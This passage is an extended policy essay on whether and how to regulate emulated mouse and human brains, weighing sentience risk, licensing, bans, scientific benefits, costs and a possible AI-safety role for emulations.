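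To show when it is acceptable to create such a being, Chomanski imagines a city whose stray kittens and puppies will all die before they can feel anything. A genie can save them, but only by placing them with families as pets. People should accept the offer if everyone in the city is just, and refuse it if everyone enjoys cruelty. Real people fall in between, so the answer depends on whether institutions can make it in owners' interests to treat their pets decently. By analogy, creating an emulated mouse may be wrong in a country with poor safeguards and acceptable in one with good safeguards.

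Chomanski considers licences, monitoring and penalties, but notes that the people running such a system would also be ordinary and self-interested. Money and prestige could influence who got a licence. Researchers have struggled even to measure how well ethics boards protect experimental subjects, and the Animal Welfare Act is a discouraging model because it excludes most laboratory mice and, according to some scholars, is underenforced. Chomanski would let humanlike emulations hire competing protection agencies and leave any that served them badly. Because animals can't sign contracts, he suggests allowing other people to sue on an emulated animal's behalf and keep part of the damages.

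That would give outsiders a reason to look for abuse, but also to hope for it. Chomanski thinks companies that insure laboratories against such lawsuits might help prevent abuse. Courts would still need proof of harm. This could be easier to get for software than for a living animal, because a laboratory could record the activity of every neuron during an experiment and an expert could study the record years later. The law would have to require laboratories to keep such records, at least in summary. Replaying the experiment to gather evidence would be a bad substitute, since it might repeat the suffering.

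Lawsuits also come too late for the first victims, so they would work best as a check on a licensing system. Legislators may find such a system easier to set up soon than later. Bradley and Saad point out that useful emulations are not imminent, so nobody yet has an incentive to discount the emulations' interests. An insect emulation could serve as practice. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) argues that it would give researchers a chance to write guidelines before anyone emulated a human.

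### A thousand copies against a hundred mice

Suppose a laboratory cancels an experiment on 100 living mice and runs 1,000 copies of one emulation instead. Assume that the living mice can certainly suffer, and that each copy would suffer as much as a mouse if it can suffer.

1. Let each living mouse's suffering count as 1 unit. Cancelling the experiment prevents 100 units.
2. If p is the probability that the emulation is sentient, the copies' expected suffering is 1,000 × p.
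3. At p = 20%, that comes to 200 units, twice as much as the laboratory prevented.
4. The two sides are equal when 1,000 × p = 100, or p = 10%.

The exchange therefore reduces expected suffering only for someone who thinks the copies have less than a 10% chance of being sentient. More generally, the break-even probability is M ÷ (N × d × s), where M is the number of mice spared, N is the number of copies, d is the length of each run relative to the live experiment, and s is the intensity of a sentient copy's suffering relative to a living mouse's.

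| Replacement for 100 living mice | Worthwhile if the probability of sentience is below |
|---|---|
| 100 copies | 100% |
| 1,000 copies | 10% |
| 1,000 copies, each run for ten times as long | 1% |
| 1,000 copies, with painkillers that remove 90% of the suffering | 100% |
| 1,000 copies, run for ten times as long with the same painkillers | 10% |

If they work, good painkillers can make up for a tenfold increase in the number of copies or their running time. A laboratory that replaced 100 mice with ten copies would reduce suffering even if the emulation were certainly sentient.

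Counting the animals used to build the emulation makes the test stricter. In the earlier example, a project that used 50,000 mice and then replaced 5% of procedures would spare 170,000 animals over 20 years. Subtracting those mice and another 20,000 animals used for checking leaves a net saving of 100,000. If laboratories ran one emulated animal for each of the 170,000 replaced, the project would be worthwhile at any probability of sentience below 59% (100,000 ÷ 170,000). With ten runs for each animal replaced, the threshold would fall to about 6%.

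Ten runs may be a low guess. Schons values emulations because they would combine a brain's realism with a computer model's ease of manipulation. That ease would tempt researchers to run experiments they would never have done on living mice, and those extra runs would spare no animals.

The calculation leaves out the value of the mice's lives and whatever else scientists learn. It also treats a 10% chance that 1,000 copies suffer as equal to the certain suffering of 100 mice. Someone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcome would accept fewer copies, because either all the copies would suffer or none would.

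A regulator could turn the result into a licence condition. If each run is as long and as unpleasant as the live experiment, and we leave aside what it took to build the emulation, the maximum number of runs justified for each living mouse spared is 1 ÷ p. A regulator would allow two runs if they thought sentience 50% likely, and a hundred if they thought it 1% likely. Anil Seth and a convinced functionalist would choose very different limits, but either limit would require the laboratory to count its runs and name the live experiments it had cancelled.

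## Reaching a human emulation without the animal stages

Limits on mouse emulation would matter less if developers could emulate a human without emulating a mouse first, and a ban on mouse emulation would give them a reason to try. Whether they could succeed depends on what researchers would learn from emulating a mouse and whether they could learn it another way.

### What a mouse would teach

Zanichelli and colleagues call the mouse the critical test of the plan to learn from small animals how brain structure determines activity. A mouse model would have to predict most of the brain's activity from structure alone. If researchers skipped the mouse emulation, they would have to run this test on a monkey or a human, with even fewer recordings to check the predictions against.

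A mouse also has features that flies and larval fish lack. Its cortex has six layers and many kinds of neuron (the Blue Brain Project's model of rat cortex distinguishes 60 by shape). Its wiring changes with experience, so researchers modeling how mammals learn would need to map and compare several mouse brains. Mapping a mouse brain would also test whether software can trace large, heavily branched neurons cheaply. Schons estimates that correcting the tracing costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. Mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require the total cost per neuron to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

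Most of these lessons don't require anyone to run an emulated mouse.

| What researchers would learn | Must they run a whole mouse model? |
|---|---|
| Which neurons the cortex contains and how each type behaves | No: they can study living mice and tissue |
| How a mammal's connections change with experience | No: they can study living mice and compare maps |
| Whether software can trace a mammal's neurons cheaply | No: mapping is enough |
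| Whether structure predicts activity in a mammal | Partly: they can test small pieces whose activity they have recorded |
| Whether all the parts together work as a mammal's brain | Yes |

A ban on running mouse emulations would therefore mainly prevent researchers from finding out whether the parts work together, which is what a developer would most want to know before risking a human emulation.

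If the law banned only mouse emulations, a team could learn what it needed by emulating a rat instead. An emulated rat would be no less likely to suffer, so the ban would not reduce that risk. A ban on emulating any rodent would close that route but leave several others.

### Mapping a mouse without running it

A team could map a whole mouse brain without ever running a model of it, so there would be no emulation that could suffer. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that even a complete parts list of a brain would be immensely useful, much as genome databases are to cell biologists. The team could count the connections between regions and improve its tracing software for use on human tissue.

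Researchers can't tell from a brain map alone whether the rules for turning structure into activity are correct. They could test the rules on pieces of brain where both structure and activity have been recorded, such as the MICrONS cube, but success there would be good evidence only about visual cortex. The test would also involve running a small model, so the law would have to specify how much of a mouse brain a team may emulate.

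Brain mapping is a good way to prepare for a human emulation, but it can't replace testing a mouse emulation well. It would also make the ban easier to get around. The map is slow and expensive to make, but a simple mouse model needs little hardware, so once the map existed, a team in a country without the ban would have much less left to do.

### Building a brain from tested pieces

The neuroscientist Randal Koene told MIRI that researchers should break neural tissue into small subsystems, work out how each one transforms its input, and show that together they reproduce the whole. His model for this was Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus, which uses equations to calculate which spikes should leave a piece of tissue from the spikes that enter it. Koene wanted doctors to try such implants in more patients with brain damage, partly because the implants need many of the same tools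 as emulation. Human emulation could then develop through medical implants that replace one part of the brain at a time, without ever falling under a ban on whole-mouse emulation.

Koene also warned that researchers would struggle to validate pieces they had chosen arbitrarily. The Allen Institute's model of a column of mouse visual cortex shows how a piece can pass one test and fail another. Its neurons responded to moving patterns much as a living mouse's do, and independent experiments confirmed some of its predictions. But when other researchers compared the electrical currents in the model with recordings from mice, the two did not match. They improved the match by adjusting connection strengths and adding feedback connections.

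A team can test a model of each brain region with recorded input, but in the assembled brain each model would receive its input from other models, and their errors could reinforce one another. Sleep and arousal depend on signals that spread across the brain, so tests of single regions would partly miss them. Testing regions separately would remove many faults before the first complete run, but if the law forbade emulated rodents, the first complete mammalian emulation would probably be of a monkey or a human.

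A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, objects to partial emulations for a different reason. It argues that AI developers could use them to make dangerous systems, and that nobody can build a whole emulation without first building partial ones. The objection therefore applies to a whole-mouse project too, but a rule that permitted only partial models would steer researchers towards the work the post most warns against.

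### Human tissue and patients with implants

In 2024 Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex that surgeons had removed during an epilepsy operation. Software identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. By the time of publication, people had fully corrected the software's reconstructions of only 104 cells, at more than 3.5 hours of expert work per neuron. At that rate, correcting the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work. Complete neurons would take longer still, because the sample is only 0.17 millimetres thick and many of its neurons' branches extend beyond it.

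Researchers can also keep slices of human tissue alive for a while. They can inject current into a single neuron, block its ion channels with drugs, or stimulate one cell and record from another. This is a better way to learn how human neurons behave than studying mice. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a study that found that neurons in macaque cortex receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than those of mice, so rules learned from a mouse might need correcting for a primate. But a slice has no body or long-range connections, and surgeons remove tissue only from places where a patient needs an operation.

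Human neurons grown in a dish could supply more data, as could mice with transplanted human cortex, which Cara (2026) describes in *Scientists Grew More Human Brain Tissue in a Mouse Than Ever Before*. But a rule meant to protect emulated mice might then increase demand for living mice with partly human brains, which would be an odd result.

Recordings from patients are valuable but cover very few neurons. In one study, surgeons placed fine probes in the brains of eight people during operations and recorded 596 neurons in total, for 10 to 20 minutes per person. The most they recorded at once was about 100, or roughly one in every 860 million neurons in the brain. One common type of implant works for years but usually picks up fewer than 150 neurons. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and by 2025 three people with paralysis had used it for over 4,900 hours.

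Patients can provide evidence about language that mice can't. When researchers recorded 272 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of five people, the activity reflected the structure of words before the people said them. A model of the human language areas could be checked against such data. But doctors choose where to put electrodes for medical reasons, and researchers can't use optogenetics in a living person. The available methods, such as magnetic stimulation through the skull, affect large groups of cells, so researchers can run perturbation tests on single human neurons only in tissue outside the body.

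Healthy volunteers are much easier to scan. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project that will collect about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people over five years and use them to train an AI model. But the standard method for measuring brain activity by MRI averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the result would be a simulation, not an emulation. Schons describes an earlier model from Fudan University in China, which ran 86 billion simulated neurons with wiring estimated from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. It covered about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed. Both projects skip the mouse stage, but neither offers a way to copy a brain neuron by neuron.

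### Starting with a human

The best argument for skipping animals is that an emulated human could describe what was wrong, for example that colours looked strange or that one arm seemed to be missing, so engineers would know where to look for the fault. An emulated mouse could show that it remembered a maze, but it couldn't describe problems like these. Such reports would be useful whether or not the emulation felt anything.

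Engineers could also compare the emulation with the person it came from. Linssen and Koene discuss a wide range of possible tests, which a team could use roughly as follows:

1. The donor takes tests of memory, attention, planning, language and movement, and records some personal memories that few other people know.
2. After the donor's death, a team maps the brain and builds the emulation.
3. The emulation takes the same tests as soon as it is running, because life as software may soon change its personality and goals.
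4. The team compares the two sets of results. It wants a match, not a high score, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia.

Unlike a mouse, a person can also consent to being copied. But the emulation has to live with the donor's decision, and a faithful copy would remember agreeing but might still change its mind.

Comparing memories works only for what Sandberg and Bostrom call a *person emulation*, a copy of one particular mind. If the first human emulation were a composite, as Schons expects, there would be no donor to compare it with. Even with a donor, a company that wanted to pass the test could train its model on the donor's diaries and recorded answers. Linssen and Koene regard a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient.

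Self-reports would also be hardest to get in the most important cases, because a badly damaged emulation might not understand the question or, like Kate Bainbridge, might be unable to answer.

Even if the emulation reported a fault, the engineers might not know which setting to change, because many different combinations of settings can produce similar brain activity. Perturbation tests could narrow the choice in a fly or a fish, but nobody can run such tests on people at scale. The engineers would have to guess, adjust the model and run it again.

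Each attempt would then be made on something like a human mind. Some faults would be simple mistakes that a team could have found in an animal model. Linssen and Koene give the example of a program whose time steps are too large, which makes neurons fire together when they shouldn't. Somebody would notice this error in a mouse model and shorten the steps, but in the first human emulation it might cause something like a seizure.

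Carboncopies, which wants human emulation to succeed, lists discarding imperfect emulations while choosing between models as an ethical problem. Sandberg told Live Science that researchers might have a duty to look after brain-damaged human emulations and might not be allowed to switch them off. He was unsure whether they could store a damaged emulation while trying to make a better one. In a passage quoted by BioEdge, he imagines a growing number of emulated "patients" who use up resources with no realistic chance of a cure. A suffering patient might ask to be switched off and have all backups destroyed, but Linssen and Koene point out that companies running emulations could disagree about whether to allow it. According to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*, Metzinger questions how anyone could ever create a human emulation without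 seriously crossing ethical boundaries.

Cost also makes developers less likely to skip the animal stages. By simple extrapolation, Schons estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion, compared with low hundreds of millions for the first mouse map. A human model would need about 20,000 chips where a mouse model needs 20, so every failed run would tie up a thousand times as much hardware. Investors who want a validated animal emulation before they pay for a larger one are unlikely to fund a human emulation without it. At current prices, a ban on mouse emulation would probably delay human emulation rather than cause a rush towards it. That could change if mapping became cheap, or if a very rich donor wanted to be first.

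### Writing a rule that developers can't skip past

A ban on emulating a single species could move the risk to a being with more to lose. To prevent this, the ban should also cover every later stage, preferably by naming mammals as a group and including humans, which the British list does not.

Legislators could instead make the animal stages compulsory, so that nobody could run a human emulation until a mouse and then a monkey emulation had passed agreed tests. Supporters of Metzinger's moratorium could hardly accept this, because it would protect emulated people by putting emulated animals at risk. Developers would also object that American law no longer requires companies to test new drugs on animals before people. But a drug trial can begin with a very low dose and stop if volunteers fall ill, and a human emulation has no obvious equivalent of a low dose.

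A ban on *running* models would leave researchers free to map brains, study tissue from surgery and record from patients. If it applied only to models with a working brainstem or a substitute for one, they could also go on testing models of separate brain regions. Most of the preparation for human emulation could therefore continue during the ban. When it ended, a developer might have a map of a human brain and tested models of its regions, but no experience of running a whole mammalian brain. The law could guard against this by requiring that the ban be lifted first for mouse emulations, and for human ones only after regulators had seen how the emulated mice fared.

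## What would be lost if work stopped at the mouse

Suppose a government lets researchers map a mouse brain and model parts of it, but bans running an emulation of the whole brain. Laboratories would keep using living mice that the emulation might have spared, and some developers would look for ways around the ban. Science, medicine and perhaps AI safety would also lose out. How much they would lose depends on which work needs a whole-brain emulation and when someone could have built one.

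### What could continue

Work on small animals would remain legal. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of brains with under a million neurons, such as those of flies, small fish, bees and mosquitoes, could arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. These emulations would help show how much data a good model needs and which structures it can leave out.

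Mapping would continue too. The American BRAIN CONNECTS programme aims to produce a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a coarser one of the human brain, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. Researchers could also keep modelling single regions of the mouse brain and comparing the models with recordings.

The ban would not affect Stanford's plan to train an AI model on human brain scans, because that model would not copy neurons. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, answer memory questions and describe what they experienced. The institute hopes the model will guide personalised treatment of brain disorders, but The Transmitter reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful.

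If the law forbade the next step, funders who care mainly about human emulation might stop paying for work that remained legal, such as emulating flies and fish.

### Experiments that need a whole mammal brain

A model of one brain region can't show all the effects of a psychiatric drug. Many antidepressants raise levels of serotonin, which a small group of brainstem neurons releases across most of the brain. A model of the cortex could show what extra serotonin does there, but not how the change feeds back to the brainstem or alters sleep and the response to threats. In a whole emulated mouse, a researcher could apply the drug's effect to one region at a time and see which change made the animal less fearful.

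Learning also involves many brain regions at once. When a mouse learns that a sound predicts food, synapses change in several of them over hours and days. Nobody can follow all of those synapses in a living animal, but in an emulation a researcher could record every one at every step, then prevent change in one region and repeat the training.

Both experiments require a model whose connections change as a mouse's do. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, calls this the critical uncertainty. Existing equations describe fairly well how a neuron responds over milliseconds, but the rules by which its connections change over hours and days are much less certain, and most brain models leave them out. According to the memo, a model without these rules would probably behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes, whereas antidepressants typically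 take weeks to work.

Researchers could look for the missing rules by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and then destroying them to see what had changed inside. A million such measurements would cost roughly $100 million, according to the memo, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need. The first convincing mouse emulation might therefore arrive years before one that could test an antidepressant.

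Long experiments would also be expensive. The memo estimates that a human emulation would need about 20,000 H100s (a common type of AI chip), mostly to hold its 170 trillion synapses in memory. The cost of a mouse can be scaled down from that:

1. A mouse has about 220 billion synapses, and 220 billion ÷ 170 trillion × 20,000 is about 26 chips.
2. At $2 per chip per hour, the emulation would cost about $52 an hour.
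3. Four weeks is 672 hours, so a four-week drug trial in real time would cost about $35,000 for each simulated mouse.

Running a mouse emulation would cost far more than keeping a living mouse for a month, so laboratories would probably save emulations for questions that living mice can't answer.

The Allen Institute hopes that a digital human brain would improve understanding of Alzheimer's disease, ALS (a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement), addiction and psychiatric disorders. An emulated mouse brain could help with some of these, probably addiction most of all, since it depends heavily on learning and reward. Alzheimer's and ALS kill neurons through processes inside the cell that a model of spikes and synapses doesn't include.

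To be useful for research on depression or addiction, an emulation would have to reproduce something like those conditions, so some of the most medically valuable experiments would also be among the most likely to cause suffering.

### Would a copy explain anything?

Promises about simulated brains have a poor record. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project, wrote in 2012 that a digital brain could transform neuroscience and medicine, and suggested that one might represent the brain's inner workings by 2020. Nobody has yet emulated even a mouse brain. Schons acknowledges in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that critics cite Blue Brain and the lack of a convincing digital worm.

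Others doubt that more data will bring understanding. *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable*, an article from the Spanish science news agency SINC, argues that growing wiring maps add to the evidence that explaining a brain takes much more than mapping it.

An emulation would add activity to the map, but it might be as hard to understand as the original brain. A team could emulate a brain without understanding it, much as a person can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. Schons quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that he did not understand what he could not create, but it doesn't follow that creating something is enough to understand it.

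The better argument for emulation is that researchers could experiment more freely on the copy than on the animal. Shiu's fly model supports this, because many of its predictions held up in living flies, but that model was very simple. If simple models produce many of the insights, a ban that allowed them would hold back science less than supporters of emulation fear.

### The value for AI safety

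Some people want emulations because they worry that advanced AI will not share human values. They hope to copy trustworthy people and run them at high speed as advisers or overseers, or to start from a human emulation and make it more intelligent. A more modest idea is to study how an emulated brain comes to value things. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values. Schons began his research with a similar motive but has become less certain because AI is developing so quickly.

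A mouse emulation could not advise anyone, and its main value for safety would be as a test before a human emulation. The memo's author thinks developers would almost certainly want to complete at least one mouse emulation first. It might also show how reward and fear shape an animal's goals. But the author expects neuroscience to produce most of its useful findings about reward long before anyone completes an emulation, and much of that work could continue under the ban.

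The memo is also sceptical about human emulations, which it puts in the mid-2040s at the earliest unless AI speeds up the work. Its author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, within 20 years and probably within five to ten.

Emulations would also be expensive. Running one would cost about $40,000 an hour at one to five times human speed, so an hour of an emulated person's work would cost $8,000–$40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The author doubts that an emulation would be more trustworthy than AI, because researchers can see more of what happens inside an AI model and will have put far more effort into aligning and testing it. An imperfect copy might also be "effectively drunk or insane", since drugs and small genetic differences already alter personality.

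The memo then estimates what $100 million spent on emulation before AGI would achieve:

1. It would bring human emulation forward by about 0.3 months.
2. If governments had paused AI development worldwide, this would raise the chance of emulations arriving before the pause collapsed by about 0.3 percentage points.
3. The chance that emulations would be useful for safety is 10%, and the chance that politics would then allow such a pause is also 10%. The chance of both is 1%.
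4. In that case, having emulations in time would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points, a figure the author calls generous.
5. The total reduction is 0.3% × 1% × 10 percentage points, or about three in a million.

This is a reasonable argument against spending the money, but it understates the potential loss from a ban. A ban could prevent human emulation from arriving before the pause ends, instead of delaying it by a week or two. On the memo's figures, the loss could then be as high as 1% × 10 percentage points, or one in a thousand, assuming emulations would otherwise certainly have arrived in time. People who worry about human extinction would not dismiss a risk of that size.

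Governments could reduce this loss by writing an exception into the ban, and if they could agree on a worldwide AI pause, they could probably also agree to suspend a ban on emulated mice. However, the percentages are guesses, and the memo by design does not cover the moral status of emulations or any role they might have after superintelligence arrives.

### How faster AI research changes the estimate

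Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply, because dozens of steps depend on one another and chemistry limits how fast many of them can go. Since he wrote, AI systems have taken on more research work, including designing models that predict zebrafish brain activity. They can reduce the time it takes to trace neurons and fit models, but can do little to speed up the growth of neurons in a dish, which take one to three months to mature.

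The memo estimates that once AGI existed, researchers would need 3–12 months to learn how neurons change and another 2–4 months to scan, emulate and test a mouse. A working mouse emulation could therefore arrive 5–16 months after AGI, if somebody paid for enough microscopes to scan the brain in weeks. If AGI arrives between 2031 and 2036, the emulation could arrive between about 2031 and 2038.

Faster AI research weakens the safety case for emulation because it makes human emulations even less likely to arrive before AGI. It could also bring a useful mouse emulation forward from the 2040s to the 2030s, so a ban with a fixed end date would block it for longer. Each blocked year might matter less, though, because the same AI systems could find treatments in other ways.

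### Counting the years

If someone could first run a useful mouse emulation in year T, a ban until 2050, the end date Metzinger proposes, would delay the benefits by 2050 − T years, or not at all if T is later than 2050. A licence that holds up each project for two years would delay the benefits by two years whatever T is.

The table's third column adds five years after the ban for teams to recruit staff and rebuild equipment, in case the ban also stops preparatory work.

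| Useful mouse emulation feasible in | Years lost: ban until 2050 | Years lost: ban plus five-year recovery | Years lost: licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 18 | 23 | 2 |
| 2040 | 10 | 15 | 2 |
| 2055 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Less time would be lost under the licence than under the simple ban if T is before 2048, and more if T is later. Someone who trusts the memo's timetable for research after AGI would take the first row seriously. The second row falls within Schons's range for a convincing emulation, and a reader who gives weight to Blue Brain's missed dates might choose the third. Someone who gave the three dates probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40% would expect to lose 7.6 years under the ban (0.2 × 18 + 0.4 × 10) and two under the licence.

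Licensing delays could add up if each project had to wait for the results of the one before. If T is 2040, five successive projects each delayed by two years would lose ten years, as much as the ban would. Regulators could avoid much of this by reviewing applications while teams were still preparing their models.

The loss from the ban also depends on whether its end date can change. Birch thinks decisions about precautions should be reviewed periodically and whenever important new evidence emerges. If T were 2032 and the ban were lifted after a review in 2040, the loss would fall from 18 years to eight.

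### The suffering a ban would prevent

The table counts only lost benefits, but every year without emulated mice is also a year in which no emulated mouse can suffer. Let b be the benefit of a year of licensed research, s the suffering it would cause if the emulations were sentient, and p the probability that they are. If T is before 2048, a ban until 2050 gives up 2048 − T more years of research than the licence does. Its net cost compared with the licence is:

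(2048 − T) × (b − p × s)

The date determines how much is at stake, but not which policy is better. The licence is better if the benefit (b) is greater than the probability of sentience (p) times the suffering if the emulations are sentient (s). If s is five times b, the ban is better whenever p is above 20%. If licence conditions such as virtual painkillers removed 90% of that suffering, s would fall to half of b, and the licence would be better even if the emulations were certainly sentient.

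The formula assumes that a government could end licensed research if it turned out badly, but that might be difficult. Bradley and Saad point out that emulations would take far more computing power to develop than to run, so a company could profit by copying them and selling their services at scale. They mainly have human emulations in mind, but the same could happen with an emulated mouse that cost $1 billion to build and $52 an hour to run. By the time anyone had good evidence of suffering, drug companies and universities might depend on the emulation.

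Suppose licensed work began in 2042, evidence of suffering appeared in 2047, and the industry took ten years to close down. The emulations would have suffered for 15 years, seven of them after Metzinger's ban would have ended. A licensing law could lower this risk by making every licence expire after a few years, so the work would stop unless regulators renewed the licences.

### Who would lose money

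Birch sees little commercial value in emulating animals. If he is right, a ban would meet little resistance from business and would destroy little investment. Two companies provide a test of his view.

Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, raised $3.5 million in its first funding round, according to Untapped Ventures, one of its investors. That is about a third of one per cent of what Schons thinks the first convincing mouse emulation would cost.

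Eon Systems aims to emulate a mouse within two years, but to do so it would have to scan brain tissue about 18 times as fast as it does now. Eon's *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* reports that the company has scanned 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain and can scan one cubic millimetre a month. At that rate, a whole mouse brain of about 440 cubic millimetres would take about 37 years. Eon says it is speeding up.

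Vance's *Connectome Pioneer Sebastian Seung Is Building A Digital Brain* (December 2025) reported on a second company, Memazing. Seung, a neuroscientist known for mapping the brain's wiring, founded it to build digital brains from maps of animal brains. Core Memory's *The Next Step Toward Understanding The Nature Of Intelligence* (2025) lists more energy-efficient AI and better alignment with human values as possible results.

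Eon promises to help humans flourish alongside superintelligence, while Memazing hopes to learn from animal brains how to build better AI. Neither pitch depends on selling emulated animals, so Birch may be right that there is little market for an emulated mouse as a product. But a ban would still matter to companies that need an emulated mouse as a step towards something else. Memazing might be able to work around a ban by borrowing a mouse's wiring without running a whole mouse brain, but Eon could not, because its method is to copy complete brains.

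Worldwide spending on brain emulation is now only in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, according to the memo. A ban would meet much stronger opposition after a company had spent $1 billion on a working mouse emulation, so a government that wants a ban has good reason to act before then.
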